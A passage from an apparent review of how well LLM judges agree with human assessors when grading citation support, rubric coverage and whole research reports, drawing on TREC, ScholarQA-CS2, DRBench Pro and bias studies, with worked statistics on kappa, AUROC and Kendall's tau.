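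The assessors and GPT-4o gave the same grade to 56% of pairs when the assessors graded from scratch, and to 72% when they started from GPT-4o's grade and edited it. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published counts, is 0.33 and 0.57 respectively. The higher figures are weaker evidence because the assessors had seen GPT-4o's grade. They seem to have corrected clear errors but let many borderline grades stand. The share of pairs that assessors graded unsupported and GPT-4o graded partly supported fell from 15.1% to 8.5%, while the share that GPT-4o graded fully supported and assessors graded unsupported stayed at about 6%. The two conditions covered different questions, which may explain part of the change.

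The next table shows the from-scratch labels as percentages of all pairs. Four of its cells follow from the published totals.

| | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: full | 30.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 | 40.8 |
| People: partial | 9.8 | 11.9 | 2.8 | 24.5 |
| People: none | 5.9 | 15.1 | 13.7 | 34.7 |
| Total | 46.1 | 35.9 | 18.0 | 100 |

With TREC's weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, the mean support scores are:

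People: (2,752 + 0.5 × 1,652) ÷ 6,742 = 0.53

GPT-4o: (3,110 + 0.5 × 2,421) ÷ 6,742 = 0.64

GPT-4o graded 11 points higher than people on average, and it gave the higher grade in 70% of the disagreements. Most of this leniency was toward bad citations. GPT-4o graded only about 40% of the pairs that people called unsupported as unsupported, and it graded most of the others as partially supported. On average, it gave these pairs 0.39 points.

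If only full support counts as a pass, GPT-4o's sensitivity is 0.745 and its specificity is 0.734, so Youden's J is 0.48. A true gain of ten points in fully supported citations would appear as a gain of about five points if the assessors were right and GPT-4o's error rates were the same for both systems.

People and GPT-4o agreed much more on the ranking of submissions than on individual labels. Kendall's tau was above 0.79 for both citation precision and citation recall, whether the assessors worked from scratch or edited. A tau of 0.79 means that they ordered roughly one pair of submissions in ten differently. Part of the agreement on recall is automatic, because both sets of scores count uncited sentences as unsupported. This rule is why one submission scored 0.698 on precision but only 0.445 on recall. Tau could also be much lower among the best submissions.

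### Reassessing the disagreements

To help judge whether GPT-4o or the assessor was wrong when they disagreed, Thakur and colleagues drew about 15 disagreements per question, 537 in total, and had another person label them from scratch. On pairs from the first condition, this person's label matched GPT-4o's 51% of the time and the original assessor's 31% of the time. On pairs from the editing condition, the shares were 52% and 37%.

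The human assessors made some clear mistakes. One answer states that Taylor Swift's romance with Joe Jonas was age-appropriate because both were 19. The cited passage says the same, yet the assessor chose "no support". On the same question, an assessor chose "full support" for a sentence about Swift and Harry Styles that the passage did not back. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes relied on what they already knew, and that they missed evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o made different mistakes. It failed to distinguish police from security specialists, overlooked the ends of sentences, and chose partial support when a passage only shared a sentence's theme.

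A sample made only of disagreements can show which of two raters is more accurate, and by how much. On the 56% of pairs where the assessor and GPT-4o chose the same grade, they were either both right or both wrong, so these pairs cannot create a difference between them. If we take the third person's grades as correct, the difference in accuracy over all from-scratch pairs is:

0.44 × (0.51 − 0.31) = 0.09

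GPT-4o would thus be about nine points more accurate than the assessors. How accurate either was remains unknown, because nobody checked the pairs to which both gave the same grade. If all those shared grades were right, GPT-4o was about 78% accurate and the assessors about 70%. Any errors among them would lower both figures.

The selection also distorts kappa. Thakur and colleagues report a kappa of 0.29 between the third person and GPT-4o and of −0.03 between the third person and the original assessors. Both values leave out the pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor agreed, so whenever the third person sided with GPT-4o, they sided against the assessor. Neither value is comparable with the 0.33 over all pairs, and the −0.03 does not show that two people agree no better than chance on citation support.

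The result also depends on one person's standards. The third person rated half of the 537 pairs as fully supported, while the assessors had done so for less than a quarter of all disagreements. A lenient reader will side with the more lenient of two raters, whether or not that rater is correct. The study makes it doubtful that the assessors' average of 0.53 is the true level of support and GPT-4o's 0.64 is too high. It does not establish that the assessors were too strict and GPT-4o was closer to the truth, which would take several careful readers and a random sample of all pairs.

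### Does a good scorer stay good on other data?

A scorer that does well on one set of questions may do badly on another. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested eight automatic scorers that are much cheaper to run than an LLM judge. Five measure how similar a claim is to its evidence, in words or in meaning. The other three are smaller models trained to decide whether a text implies a claim. The test data came from AttributionBench, a collection of 1,610 claims with human labels from four sources.

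Ding and colleagues measure each scorer by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three supported claims score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unsupported claims score 0.6 and 0.2. The supported claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect scorer has an AUROC of 1, and a random one has 0.5.

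AUROC needs no pass mark, so it is useful for comparing scorers with different scales. For the same reason, it does not measure leniency. If a judge added 0.1 to every score in the example, the AUROC would not change.

The table gives results for three of the eight scorers, the best of the eight on each source, and a prompted judge, Claude Opus 4.8. BERTScore compares the words of two texts by their meaning in context, and MiniCheck is a model built to check claims against documents.

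| Source of the claims | Entailment model | BERTScore | MiniCheck | Best of eight | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight on AttributedQA and almost useless on LFQA. The failure is specific to this model, since another entailment model, trained on fact-checking data, reached 0.72 on LFQA. Long evidence is a more likely cause than long answers alone. The average source text has 321 words in LFQA and 103 in AttributedQA, and the same model was the best of the eight, with 0.80, on HAGRID, a separate set of long answers with short cited quotes. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because when Ding and colleagues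 compared only texts of 89 to 180 words, the model still scored 0.93 on AttributedQA and 0.60 on ExpertQA.

Choosing a scorer by its average on other data did not help. Ding and colleagues picked the scorer with the best average on three sources and applied it to the fourth, where it fell short of the best available scorer by 0.17 on average. Using MiniCheck for every source would have reduced that gap to 0.04. In a test on eight other datasets with 7,336 pairs, the entailment model's scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.95, and four scorers each came first at least once.

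The prompted judge, Claude, had no such collapses, and its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.92. These values are less certain than those of the other scorers because 72 of the 480 sampled claims received no valid score. When Ding and colleagues gave the missing claims a neutral 0.5, the range was 0.71 to 0.89. They also cut the evidence to 1,500 characters, which is probably shorter than the average LFQA text, so Claude may have lacked the decisive passage in some cases. Claude cost about a hundred times as much as the small models and was still far less reliable on ExpertQA than on AttributedQA.

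### Two judges can agree and both differ from people

Many developers use a second model to check the first. Ding and colleagues tested this practice by having Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 separately label 160 AttributionBench claims, 40 from each source, as attributable or not. The two models, which come from different companies, agreed closely with each other (kappa of 0.83) but much less with the human labels (kappa of about 0.47).

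These figures imply that the two models mostly disagreed with the human labels on the same claims. Suppose that half of the 160 claims are supported. A kappa of 0.47 then means that each model matched about 73.5% of the labels. If the models had disagreed with the labels independently, they would have agreed with each other on about 61% of the claims, for a kappa of 0.22. Their kappa of 0.83 corresponds to agreement on about 92%, so when one model disagreed with a label, the other must have disagreed with it too roughly five times in six.

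Either the models shared the same errors or the human labels were wrong in the same places, and the results by source don't show which. On AttributedQA, where the claims are short, Claude and GPT-5.4 matched 93% and 88% of the human labels. On ExpertQA they matched 58% and 63%, and none of the eight automatic scorers did well there either. The ExpertQA labels may be unreliable, or people may have used information missing from the evidence. The models agreed closely with each other on Stanford-GenSearch (kappa 0.90), so a developer with no human labels would have trusted them most there, even though they often differed from people.

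The TREC disagreements show a similar pattern with older models. Thakur and colleagues also gave the 537 pairs to Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, with the same prompt as GPT-4o. On the pairs from the first condition, its kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60, twice the third person's. Both models chose partial support for about half of the pairs and "no support" for only a few. If a preference for the middle grade is common among language models, averaging the verdicts of several judges will preserve it.

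High agreement between judges shows that the prompt is clear enough for different models to apply it consistently, but it is weak evidence that they apply the standard a careful reader would.

### Stricter readers of research reports

TREC answers are fairly short, and their sources are single passages from web pages. Hwang and colleagues examined citations in computer science research reports. In their main study, experts chose which claims to check and often chose different ones from the judge, so their follow-up study used fixed claims. Fifteen researchers in language processing and AI assessed 80 randomly assigned claims alongside excerpts from the cited sources. They were to call a claim fully supported only if the sources supported every part of it.

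The judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash by default) agreed with the researchers on 69% of verdicts about whether a claim was fully supported and on 75% of verdicts about whether a single citation supported its claim. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the judge passed a claim that the researchers failed. Of 80 claims, only the judge passed about 21 and only the researchers passed about 4, so the judge's share of fully supported claims was more than 20 points higher. With 80 claims, the 95% margin of error on the 69% is about ten points either way, but a split of 21 to 4 is very unlikely to be chance.

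Much of the disagreement came from Elicit, a commercial research assistant whose claims the researchers often found confusing. Without Elicit, agreement rose to 75% on full support and 81% on single citations. Hwang and colleagues take this as a sign that unclear claims caused the disagreements more than a basic conflict between people and the judge did. That may be right, but if a judge accepts unclear claims that readers reject, it still favors the systems that write them.

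### Studies that report high agreement

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports much closer agreement between people and an older, smaller judge, GPT-4o-mini. The researchers had it grade how faithfully answers from ten commercial models with web search reflect the pages they cite. The grades were supported, amplified (the answer overstates the source), contradicted, misattributed and fabricated. Three people labeled 200 of these citations, and GPT-4o-mini matched their majority vote on 90.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.86.

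Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *MMLONGCITE*, tested GPT-5.2 as a judge of answers that cite images and video frames. Three doctoral students scored 160 answers from two systems using the same criteria as GPT-5.2. The rank correlation between the students' average scores and GPT-5.2's was 0.90 to 0.91 for citation precision and 0.92 to 0.93 for citation recall. These correlations compare scores for whole answers, so they cannot show whether GPT-5.2 is too lenient and are not comparable with 56% or 69% agreement on single labels.

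Two more studies from 2026 used newer judges on single claims. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models had to back clinical claims with verbatim quotes. Two annotators labeled 70 pairs of claim and quote that DeepSeek V4 Flash had already graded. They agreed with the judge on 91% and 89% of the pairs, with kappas of 0.86 and 0.81. In the published counts, the judge was stricter in every disagreement, 6 with one annotator and 8 with the other.

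*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compares Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast with two annotators. The judges agreed with the first annotator on 80% to 90% of 102 claims, and somewhat more often with the second on another 101. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, apparently because it applied a rule against overstatement more strictly. Grok agreed least with both annotators and was the more lenient judge in the main analysis. The sample contained equal numbers of claims that Gemini had passed and failed, so the comparison between Gemini and the other two is not neutral.

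LLM judges can be more lenient or stricter than people. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were more lenient than the people they were compared with, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was stricter and GPT-5.2 was stricter than one annotator. Newer models may be more careful, or their prompts may have defined overstatement more precisely. No study ran an old and a new judge with the same prompt on the same human labels, so either explanation could be right. None of these judges is among the strongest models of late 2026.

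### What could explain the gap

The number of grades explains part of the difference in agreement. In the TREC labels, 83% of the disagreements involved the grade "partial support". Merging it with either of the other grades raises exact agreement from 56% to about 74%. That is close to the 69% and 75% that Hwang and colleagues found with yes-or-no verdicts, but well below 90%. The number of grades cannot be the main reason, because Seo and colleagues used more grades than TREC and still found higher agreement.

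The selection of items in *Verifiable by Construction* affects agreement less than one might expect. *Verifiable by Construction* used 30 pairs that the judge had called fully supported, 30 partly supported and 10 neither. This selection could inflate agreement if it favored the grades on which the judge is most reliable. In the TREC labels, people confirmed 66% of GPT-4o's "full" labels, 33% of "partial" and 76% of "none". At those rates, they would have agreed with GPT-4o on only 53% of the pairs in a sample with the same 30-30-10 split. One annotator in *Verifiable by Construction* confirmed 30 of 30, 26 of 30 and 8 of 10, or 91% of the pairs.

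The texts themselves probably affected how often judges and people agreed. A verbatim quote is short and contains the exact words that are supposed to support the claim, so neither a person nor a judge has to search for them. TREC assessors had to find the evidence in a passage, and some of them missed it. Length alone doesn't explain the results, however, because Seo and colleagues compared answers with the text of whole web pages. Their citations may have been easier to judge because GPT-4o-mini labeled most of those in the full dataset as either fully supported or completely fabricated. Of the 200 citations that people checked, 140 came from these two extremes, and the other 60 were intermediate cases that Seo and colleagues deliberately included.

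The most important difference between the studies seems to be the quality of the human labels. In each study where the judge agreed closely with people, the people also agreed closely with each other. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81 among the three annotators of Seo and colleagues and between 0.84 and 0.92 for the citation scores of Zhou and colleagues. The two annotators in *Verifiable by Construction* had a kappa of 0.85. At TREC, assessors labeled about 300 pairs per question from scratch, and only one person's label counted for each pair, so a tired assessor's mistake counted as a disagreement with GPT-4o. A majority vote of three would often have corrected it.

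Voting adds little when the annotators are consistent. GPT-4o-mini's average kappa with the individual annotators was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for their majority. The smaller studies' advantage must come mainly from clearer cases, clearer rules or more careful reading, all of which make people agree even before a vote. Neither Thakur and colleagues nor Hwang and colleagues report how often two people agreed on a random sample of their pairs. Without that figure, we cannot tell how much of the gap between 56% and full agreement was due to errors by the judge.

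## Do judges agree with people on which answer is better?

Judges agree with people less often about whole reports than about single citations, but people also agree with each other less often about whole reports. Low agreement can mean that the judge is poor, or that experts don't share a standard it could match.

### The ScholarQA-CS2 validation

Hwang and colleagues hired five experts to compare reports on 200 research questions in computer science. For each question, two experts read the same three reports and ranked them by personal preference, with ties allowed. The reports came from six systems: Elicit, OpenAI Deep Research, Perplexity, Storm and two from the Allen Institute for AI, which also built the benchmark. Each question's three reports form three pairs, so the study has 600 pairs, each ranked by two experts.

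The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each report separately on relevance, rubric coverage, citation precision and citation recall, and the report with the higher average won. If the averages differed by less than a set threshold, the pair counted as a tie. The researchers chose the threshold so that the judge's scores produced ties about as often as the experts did.

The judge agreed with the experts on 51.6% of pairs, slightly less often than the two experts agreed with each other (55.0%). Both rates are low, given that two raters guessing among the three possible verdicts would agree on between a third and a half of the pairs, depending on how often they chose a tie.

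Ties account for much of the disagreement between experts. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises from 55.0% to 82.9% with half credit for pairs on which only one expert chose a tie. But half credit could raise agreement to at most 77.5%, even if every disagreement involved a tie. The reported figure would fit full credit, which would mean that only one expert chose a tie on about 28% of pairs and the experts picked opposite winners on about 17%. Half credit would then give 69%.

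The reported tau between the judge's and the experts' rankings of systems is 0.40. Six systems form only 15 pairs, so each reversed pair lowers tau by 0.13. The published ranks agree on 11 of the 15 pairs, giving a tau of 0.47. The paper does not explain the difference, but 0.40 could be an average over the two sets of 100 questions. A random ranking of six systems would reach 0.47 or more about 14% of the time, so neither value is strong evidence that the judge can rank systems. Tau was 0.25 for single reports.

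Three of the four reversed pairs involve Elicit, which the judge ranked second and the experts fifth. Without Elicit, the reported tau rises to 0.70. The researchers had converted all reports to one format to hide which system wrote them, and they suspect that this made Elicit's reports look worse than intended. They may be right, but they excluded Elicit only after seeing the disagreement. A developer can't know in advance whether the judge and experts will disagree as much about a new system.

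The choice of systems matters even more for agreement on pairs.

| Systems compared | Experts with each other | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| All except Elicit | 57.0% | 58.9% |
| Three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| Two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| Three most distinct | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| Two most distinct | 73.1% | 83.7% |

Each pair of systems was compared only about 40 times on average, so the figures for any one pair are rough. The judge agreed with experts on more than 80% of comparisons between a strong and a weak system, but did no better than chance on the two best. This is the same problem as the low tau among top systems at TREC 2024. Because agreement depends on how much the systems differ in quality, it is also hard to compare across benchmarks. Hwang and colleagues list three other benchmarks that compared only three or four systems, with agreement of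 68% to 84% between experts and 50% to 75% between judge and experts.

### Asking experts about one quality at a time

An expert's overall preference is a poor test of a judge's score for coverage or relevance, because the expert may prefer a report for other reasons. Hwang and colleagues therefore ran a smaller study in which experts also rated each report on the judge's four measures. The experts marked irrelevant passages, rated coverage on a five-point scale and checked five to eight claims against their citations. Each set of three reports took about 90 minutes, twice as long as ranking alone.

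Four experts did this for 20 existing questions in or near their field, which gave 60 pairs. The table shows how often each of the judge's scores led to the same result (the same winner or a tie) as the experts' preferences, and how often it led to the same result as their ratings of the same quality.

| Judge's score | Agreement with overall preference | Agreement with ratings of the same quality |
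|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| Rubric coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% |
| Average of all four | 65.0% | 66.7% |

The coverage score looks useless when compared with overall preference, but fairly good when compared with experts' ratings of coverage. A developer who had only the preferences might have discarded a measure that worked. Using experts' ratings did not improve the results for citation precision, possibly because the experts and the judge often checked different claims. The follow-up study avoided this problem by using fixed claims.

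The average of the four scores agreed with preferences about as often as it agreed with the average of the experts' ratings. It agreed with preferences more often than any single score did, both here and in the main study. Experts seem to consider several qualities when they choose a report, and errors in individual scores seem to partly cancel out in the average.

### Experts who wrote the questions themselves

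Hwang and colleagues repeated the study with five experts, who each wrote five questions on a topic they knew very well, often from their own research. Agreement between the judge's average score and the experts' preferences fell from 65.0% to 57.3%, and tau for single reports fell from 0.50 to 0.25. One would expect the opposite, since experts should give better labels and a good judge should agree with those more closely.

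Someone who wrote the question probably has more specific expectations about the answer, including some the question doesn't mention. This would explain why agreement on citation recall fell from 63.3% to 53.3%, since a specialist may want stronger evidence for a claim than the judge requires. But agreement on relevance rose from 43.3% to 54.7%.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are closer to near-experts than to deep experts, but the evidence is suggestive at best. Agreement fell by 7.7 points from the first study to the second. With 60 and 75 pairs, that difference has a standard error of about 8 points, even if every pair is treated as independent. The two studies also used different questions, and the second added an expert and replaced Elicit with Falcon. Dropping Elicit should have raised agreement, if anything, which makes the fall a little more convincing.

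In a further experiment, researchers showed experts 151 cases in which they had disagreed with the judge about relevance, along with the judge's reasoning where it was available. Experts could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's or call the difference subjective. They kept their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time, whether or not they had written the question. Near-experts switched to the judge's answer more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. The judge's reasoning may have persuaded some of them, as in other studies that show people the judge's verdict. But if the experts' answers are sincere, few of these disagreements were clear errors by the judge.

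### Agreement on nuggets

Nugget scoring replaces the broad question of which answer is better with a list of narrow ones. At TREC 2024, Pradeep and colleagues had GPT-4o and NIST assessors mark the same nuggets in the same answers. On nugget lists that assessors had edited, both found full support in 23.8% of cases, while assessors found it in 35.6% and GPT-4o in 27.2%. If only full support counts as a pass, as in strict nugget recall, then:

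Sensitivity = 23.8 ÷ 35.6 = 0.67

Specificity = (64.4 − 3.4) ÷ 64.4 = 0.95

Youden's J = 0.67 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.62

Kappa on these figures is 0.65, and the values are almost the same for the lists that assessors wrote from scratch. GPT-4o missed a third of the nuggets that assessors found but rarely credited one that they had not found. It was too lenient on citations in the same contest, so a model's strictness on one task is a poor guide to its strictness on another. No second assessor marked the same nuggets, so we don't know how well people agree with each other on this task.

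Writing the list causes more disagreement than marking the answers. When GPT-4o did both, its rankings for each question had an average tau of 0.49 with the human rankings. When it only marked answers against lists that assessors had edited, the average rose to 0.66. Across all individual answers, tau rose from 0.33 to 0.60.

For the question about African rulers and the triangle trade, the same answer scored differently on two samples of nuggets. On five of GPT-4o's own nuggets, it covered half of the vital ones, for a strict recall of 0.5. Pradeep and colleagues also print five nuggets from the edited list. Only one of these is vital, that African rulers sold slaves to European traders, and the assessor found it in the answer, for a recall of 1. The other four are optional details, such as the sale of criminals and debtors, and the assessor found none of them.

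Assessors needed about an hour per question to edit GPT-4o's draft list and two and a half hours to write one from scratch. The overall ranking from fully automatic scoring had a tau of 0.89 with the ranking from edited lists and human marking (36 questions), compared with 0.73 for lists written from scratch (20 questions). With only 20 of the 36 questions, the tau for edited lists was 0.83, so the smaller sample explains part of the gap. The rest may come from anchoring, because assessors who start from a model's draft probably keep some of its choices.

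Human-written rubrics are not necessarily a better standard than model-written ones. Hwang and colleagues had their five experts read the reports and then rank three rubrics for the same question. The benchmark's rubric, which Claude Opus 4 had assembled from the content of several reports, won 70% of its comparisons. A rubric that a model wrote from memory won 40%, and one written by people won 28%. A low correlation with a human-written rubric may therefore partly reflect gaps in that rubric.

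### Rubrics and the formula that combines them

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested rubric scoring at two levels. The benchmark has 144 research tasks and 44,102 rubric items, about 300 per task. To satisfy an item, a report must cover a specific relationship between two topics, such as a person and a company. The relationships come from Wikipedia links. For each task, they form a tree with ten main branches, each up to three steps long.

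The single-item test compared the judge's verdicts with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 items from 12 reports and measured agreement with macro-F1. For the verdict "covered", F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's "covered" verdicts that match the labels and the share of items labeled "covered" that the judge finds. Macro-F1 averages this with the F1 for "not covered", so a judge can't score well just by favoring the more common verdict.

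| Judge | Two grades | Three grades |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.893 | 0.806 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.865 | 0.630 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.840 | 0.718 |

All three judges did worse when they also had to distinguish partial from full coverage, as GPT-4o did on nuggets and citations. Huang and colleagues therefore count partial coverage as no coverage. If the human reviewers started from a model's verdicts, these figures overstate how well the judges agree with people who work independently.

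Three experts rated 72 whole reports, six on each of 12 tasks, for breadth, depth and overall quality. Within a task, the tau between their mean ratings and the benchmark's scores averaged between 0.70 and 0.75 for each quality, much higher than the 0.25 for single reports in the ScholarQA-CS2 study. Averaging three experts' ratings reduces the effect of individual taste, and asking about breadth and depth brings the ratings closer to what the benchmark measures. The two studies also used different systems and questions, so the difference isn't evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better judge than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

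Agreement with the experts depended heavily on the formula that turned item verdicts into a score. A simple share of covered items had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the experts' overall ratings, while Huang and colleagues' formula reached 0.83 with the same verdicts. Its breadth score gives the main branches equal weight, however many items they contain. Its depth score gives more weight to the best-developed branches and rewards unbroken chains of related facts. Experts apparently don't judge a report by counting its facts, so a benchmark can agree poorly with people even if the judge marks nearly every item correctly.

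### The same judge on different tasks

A judge that works on one set of questions may fail on another. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) provides a shared test for this, built from three TREC 2025 tracks (contests) on long answers with citations. Developers submit a judge, which scores all the systems in each track, and the test compares its rankings with the official ones.

The pilot used two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, with simple prompts for a single grade from 0 to 3. It also included a baseline without a language model, which scores an answer by its length and the words it shares with the question. The table gives Kendall's tau with the official ranking in two of the tracks. Values in brackets use a version of tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

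| Judge | DRAGUN | RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Word-matching baseline | 0.53 (0.27) | 0.26 (0.08) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 (0.34) | 0.49 (0.21) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.43 (0.36) | 0.51 (0.33) |

In DRAGUN, systems write reports that help readers decide whether to trust a news article. The baseline had the highest tau on this track, although it was worse than both models at ordering the best systems. Farzi and colleagues attribute the baseline's success to the unusual task. The result is more worrying because DRAGUN is the track whose reference scores rely most on human judgment. Human assessors wrote its rubrics and judged the reports, whereas GPT-4.1 marked the answers for the nugget scores in the RAG track.

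Values were much higher on the third track, RAGTIME, where tau reached 0.69 for nugget coverage. The official scores for this track came from Llama 3.3 70B, so tau here measures agreement between language models. Llama 3.1 matched those scores slightly better than Qwen2.5 did, while Qwen2.5 did better on the other two tracks. Farzi and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.1 had the advantage on RAGTIME because it is from the same model family as the official judge.

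DRAGUN reports may be easier to judge with better instructions. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers* (2026) describes a judge that checks each report against the assessors' own rubric answers and classifies those answers as supported, partly supported, contradicted or omitted. Its correlations with the human ranking were similar to those at TREC 2024, where tau was roughly 0.7 to 0.9. This fits the nugget results, where GPT-4o also did better once people had decided what a good answer should contain.

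The pilot's judges are weak by the standards of late 2026. A full contest, TREC Auto-Judge, accepted newer judges for systems from two TREC 2026 tracks until October 14, 2026. The comparison with human assessments follows the TREC conference.

### Crowdworkers, finance experts and survey readers

GPT-4o agreed least with crowdworkers. For *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) collected six answers to each of 65 TREC questions, three written by people and three by GPT-4o. For each pair of answers, five crowdworkers said which was better overall and on six specific qualities, such as breadth and coherence. GPT-4o judged part of the same set.

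Krippendorff's alpha among the crowdworkers averaged only 0.19. It rose to 0.41 after the researchers used a statistical model of each worker's competence to remove roughly the least reliable quarter. Some of this rise is automatic, because such a model rates workers partly by how often they agree with others. On about a fifth of the pairs, the crowd reached no majority on most of the qualities. Three of the researchers judged 30 of these pairs and had an alpha of 0.03, so expertise did not help where the answers were nearly equal.

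Alpha between GPT-4o and the crowd's combined verdicts ranged from 0.00 to 0.16. Inconsistency in GPT-4o's verdicts doesn't explain this low agreement, since its verdicts on overall quality had an alpha of 0.86 when the order of the answers changed and each quality had a separate prompt. Its verdicts on different qualities were also closely correlated, as if one general preference determined most of them, while the crowd distinguished more between qualities. As with the crowd ratings of news summaries in SummEval, the workers and the model seem to have applied different standards, and we can't tell from the study whose were closer to an expert's.

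Agreement was much higher in a study of financial questions that have a correct answer. In *FINLFQA*, Long, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o excerpts from two companies' reports, the question, a reference answer and the answer to grade. Two people with a finance background rated 50 answers on the same criteria. The correlation between their scores and GPT-4o's was 0.85 for the total, 0.81 for both accuracy and numerical correctness, and 0.63 for whether the reports supported the claims.

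The reference answer probably explains much of this pattern. The judge can largely tell from it whether the answer and its figures are right, but still has to search some 2,200 words of company reports to check the evidence. With 50 answers, the 95% interval for the 0.63 is about 0.43 to 0.77. The reference answers are only about 50 words long, so the 0.85 is weak evidence of how well judges agree with people on research reports.

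A judge can also come close to human agreement on long texts when it has no reference answer. *DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 to grade literature surveys on detailed criteria. Its kappa with experts was 0.65, compared with 0.70 between people. The systems' average scores ranged widely, from 5.7 to 8.3 out of 10, which may have made the verdicts easier.

### A poor judge or no shared standard?

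In the ScholarQA-CS2 study, the judge matched only 62.4% of the verdicts on which both experts agreed. This suggests that disagreement between experts is not the only cause of the judge's low agreement with them. But a third expert would not have matched all of these verdicts either, because two people who are unsure sometimes give the same verdict by chance.

A simple model gives an idea of how often this happens. Suppose every expert sees the right verdict on a third of the pairs and guesses among the three verdicts on the rest. Two experts would then agree on 56% of pairs, close to the 55.0% in the study:

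1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.56

All three experts would agree on 41% of pairs:

1/3 + 2/3 × 1/9 = 0.41

A third expert would therefore match 0.41 ÷ 0.56, or 73%, of the verdicts that the first two shared. The judge's 62.4% is about 11 points lower. The 73% is only a rough guide because it assumes that experts either know or guess, which is a simplification. It suggests that most of the gap between 62.4% and 100% comes from human disagreement, and a smaller part from the judge or its scoring formula.

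Changing the judge made little difference. Hwang and colleagues rescored the reports with other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5, and agreement with experts stayed between 51.5% and 57.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 52.0%, which suggests that the problem was not just that Gemini 2.5 Flash was too weak. However, every judge scored the same four qualities with equal weights, so a stronger model could not correct for anything the formula leaves out.

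The experts weighed these qualities differently. One expert's preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's followed citation recall and relevance. Their preferences also depended to different degrees on their ratings of organization and flow, which the benchmark doesn't score. A judge that measured all four qualities perfectly and averaged them would still often disagree with both of these experts. A developer could reduce this disagreement by weighting the qualities for a particular group of readers, but the score would then be valid only for that group.

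## Which biases do judges show, and how large are they?

To isolate a bias, researchers change one feature of an answer, keep everything else as similar as they can, and count how often the judge's verdict changes. A preference for that feature is a bias only if the feature doesn't make the answer better, which is often harder to show than the preference.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges between April and June 2025 on pairs of answers that had the same content but differed in formatting or length. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the pairs. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie.

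Bias score = share of pairs on which the judge prefers the answer with the feature − share on which it prefers the other answer

If a judge prefers the formatted answer on 80% of pairs and the plain one on 10%, with ties on the rest, its score is 0.70. The formatted answers used markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold type.

| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
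|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

### Formatting

Formatting was the largest bias for three of the five judges and nearly the largest for Llama. To find out whether people also prefer markdown, Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and 73% to 97% for the other four judges. The two readers agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so neither version was clearly better. With so few pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of 12 to 18 points, so only the judges near the top of the range clearly favored markdown more than the readers did.

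Some of the preference for markdown may reflect real quality, because headings and lists probably make a technical explanation easier to follow. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time for mathematics questions, but had scores of only 0.25 and 0.00 for creative writing. Evaluators can avoid the problem by converting all answers to one format, as Hwang and colleagues did, but the conversion can make one system's reports look worse.

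### Length

For the length test, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. Three judges preferred the longer versions, while Claude leaned toward the shorter ones. With 50 pairs, the 95% margin of error can be as large as 0.28, so Claude's −0.12 is weak evidence of a preference for brevity. But the gap between Claude and Llama is too large to be chance, so a length correction that works for one judge may not work for another.

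Soumik also cut 25 complete answers to about 40% of their length, and the judges preferred the full version 88% to 100% of the time. This shows that Claude and GPT-4o could recognize missing content, but the other judges may have preferred the full versions only because they were longer. No people rated the expanded answers, and a 64-word answer may well benefit from elaboration.

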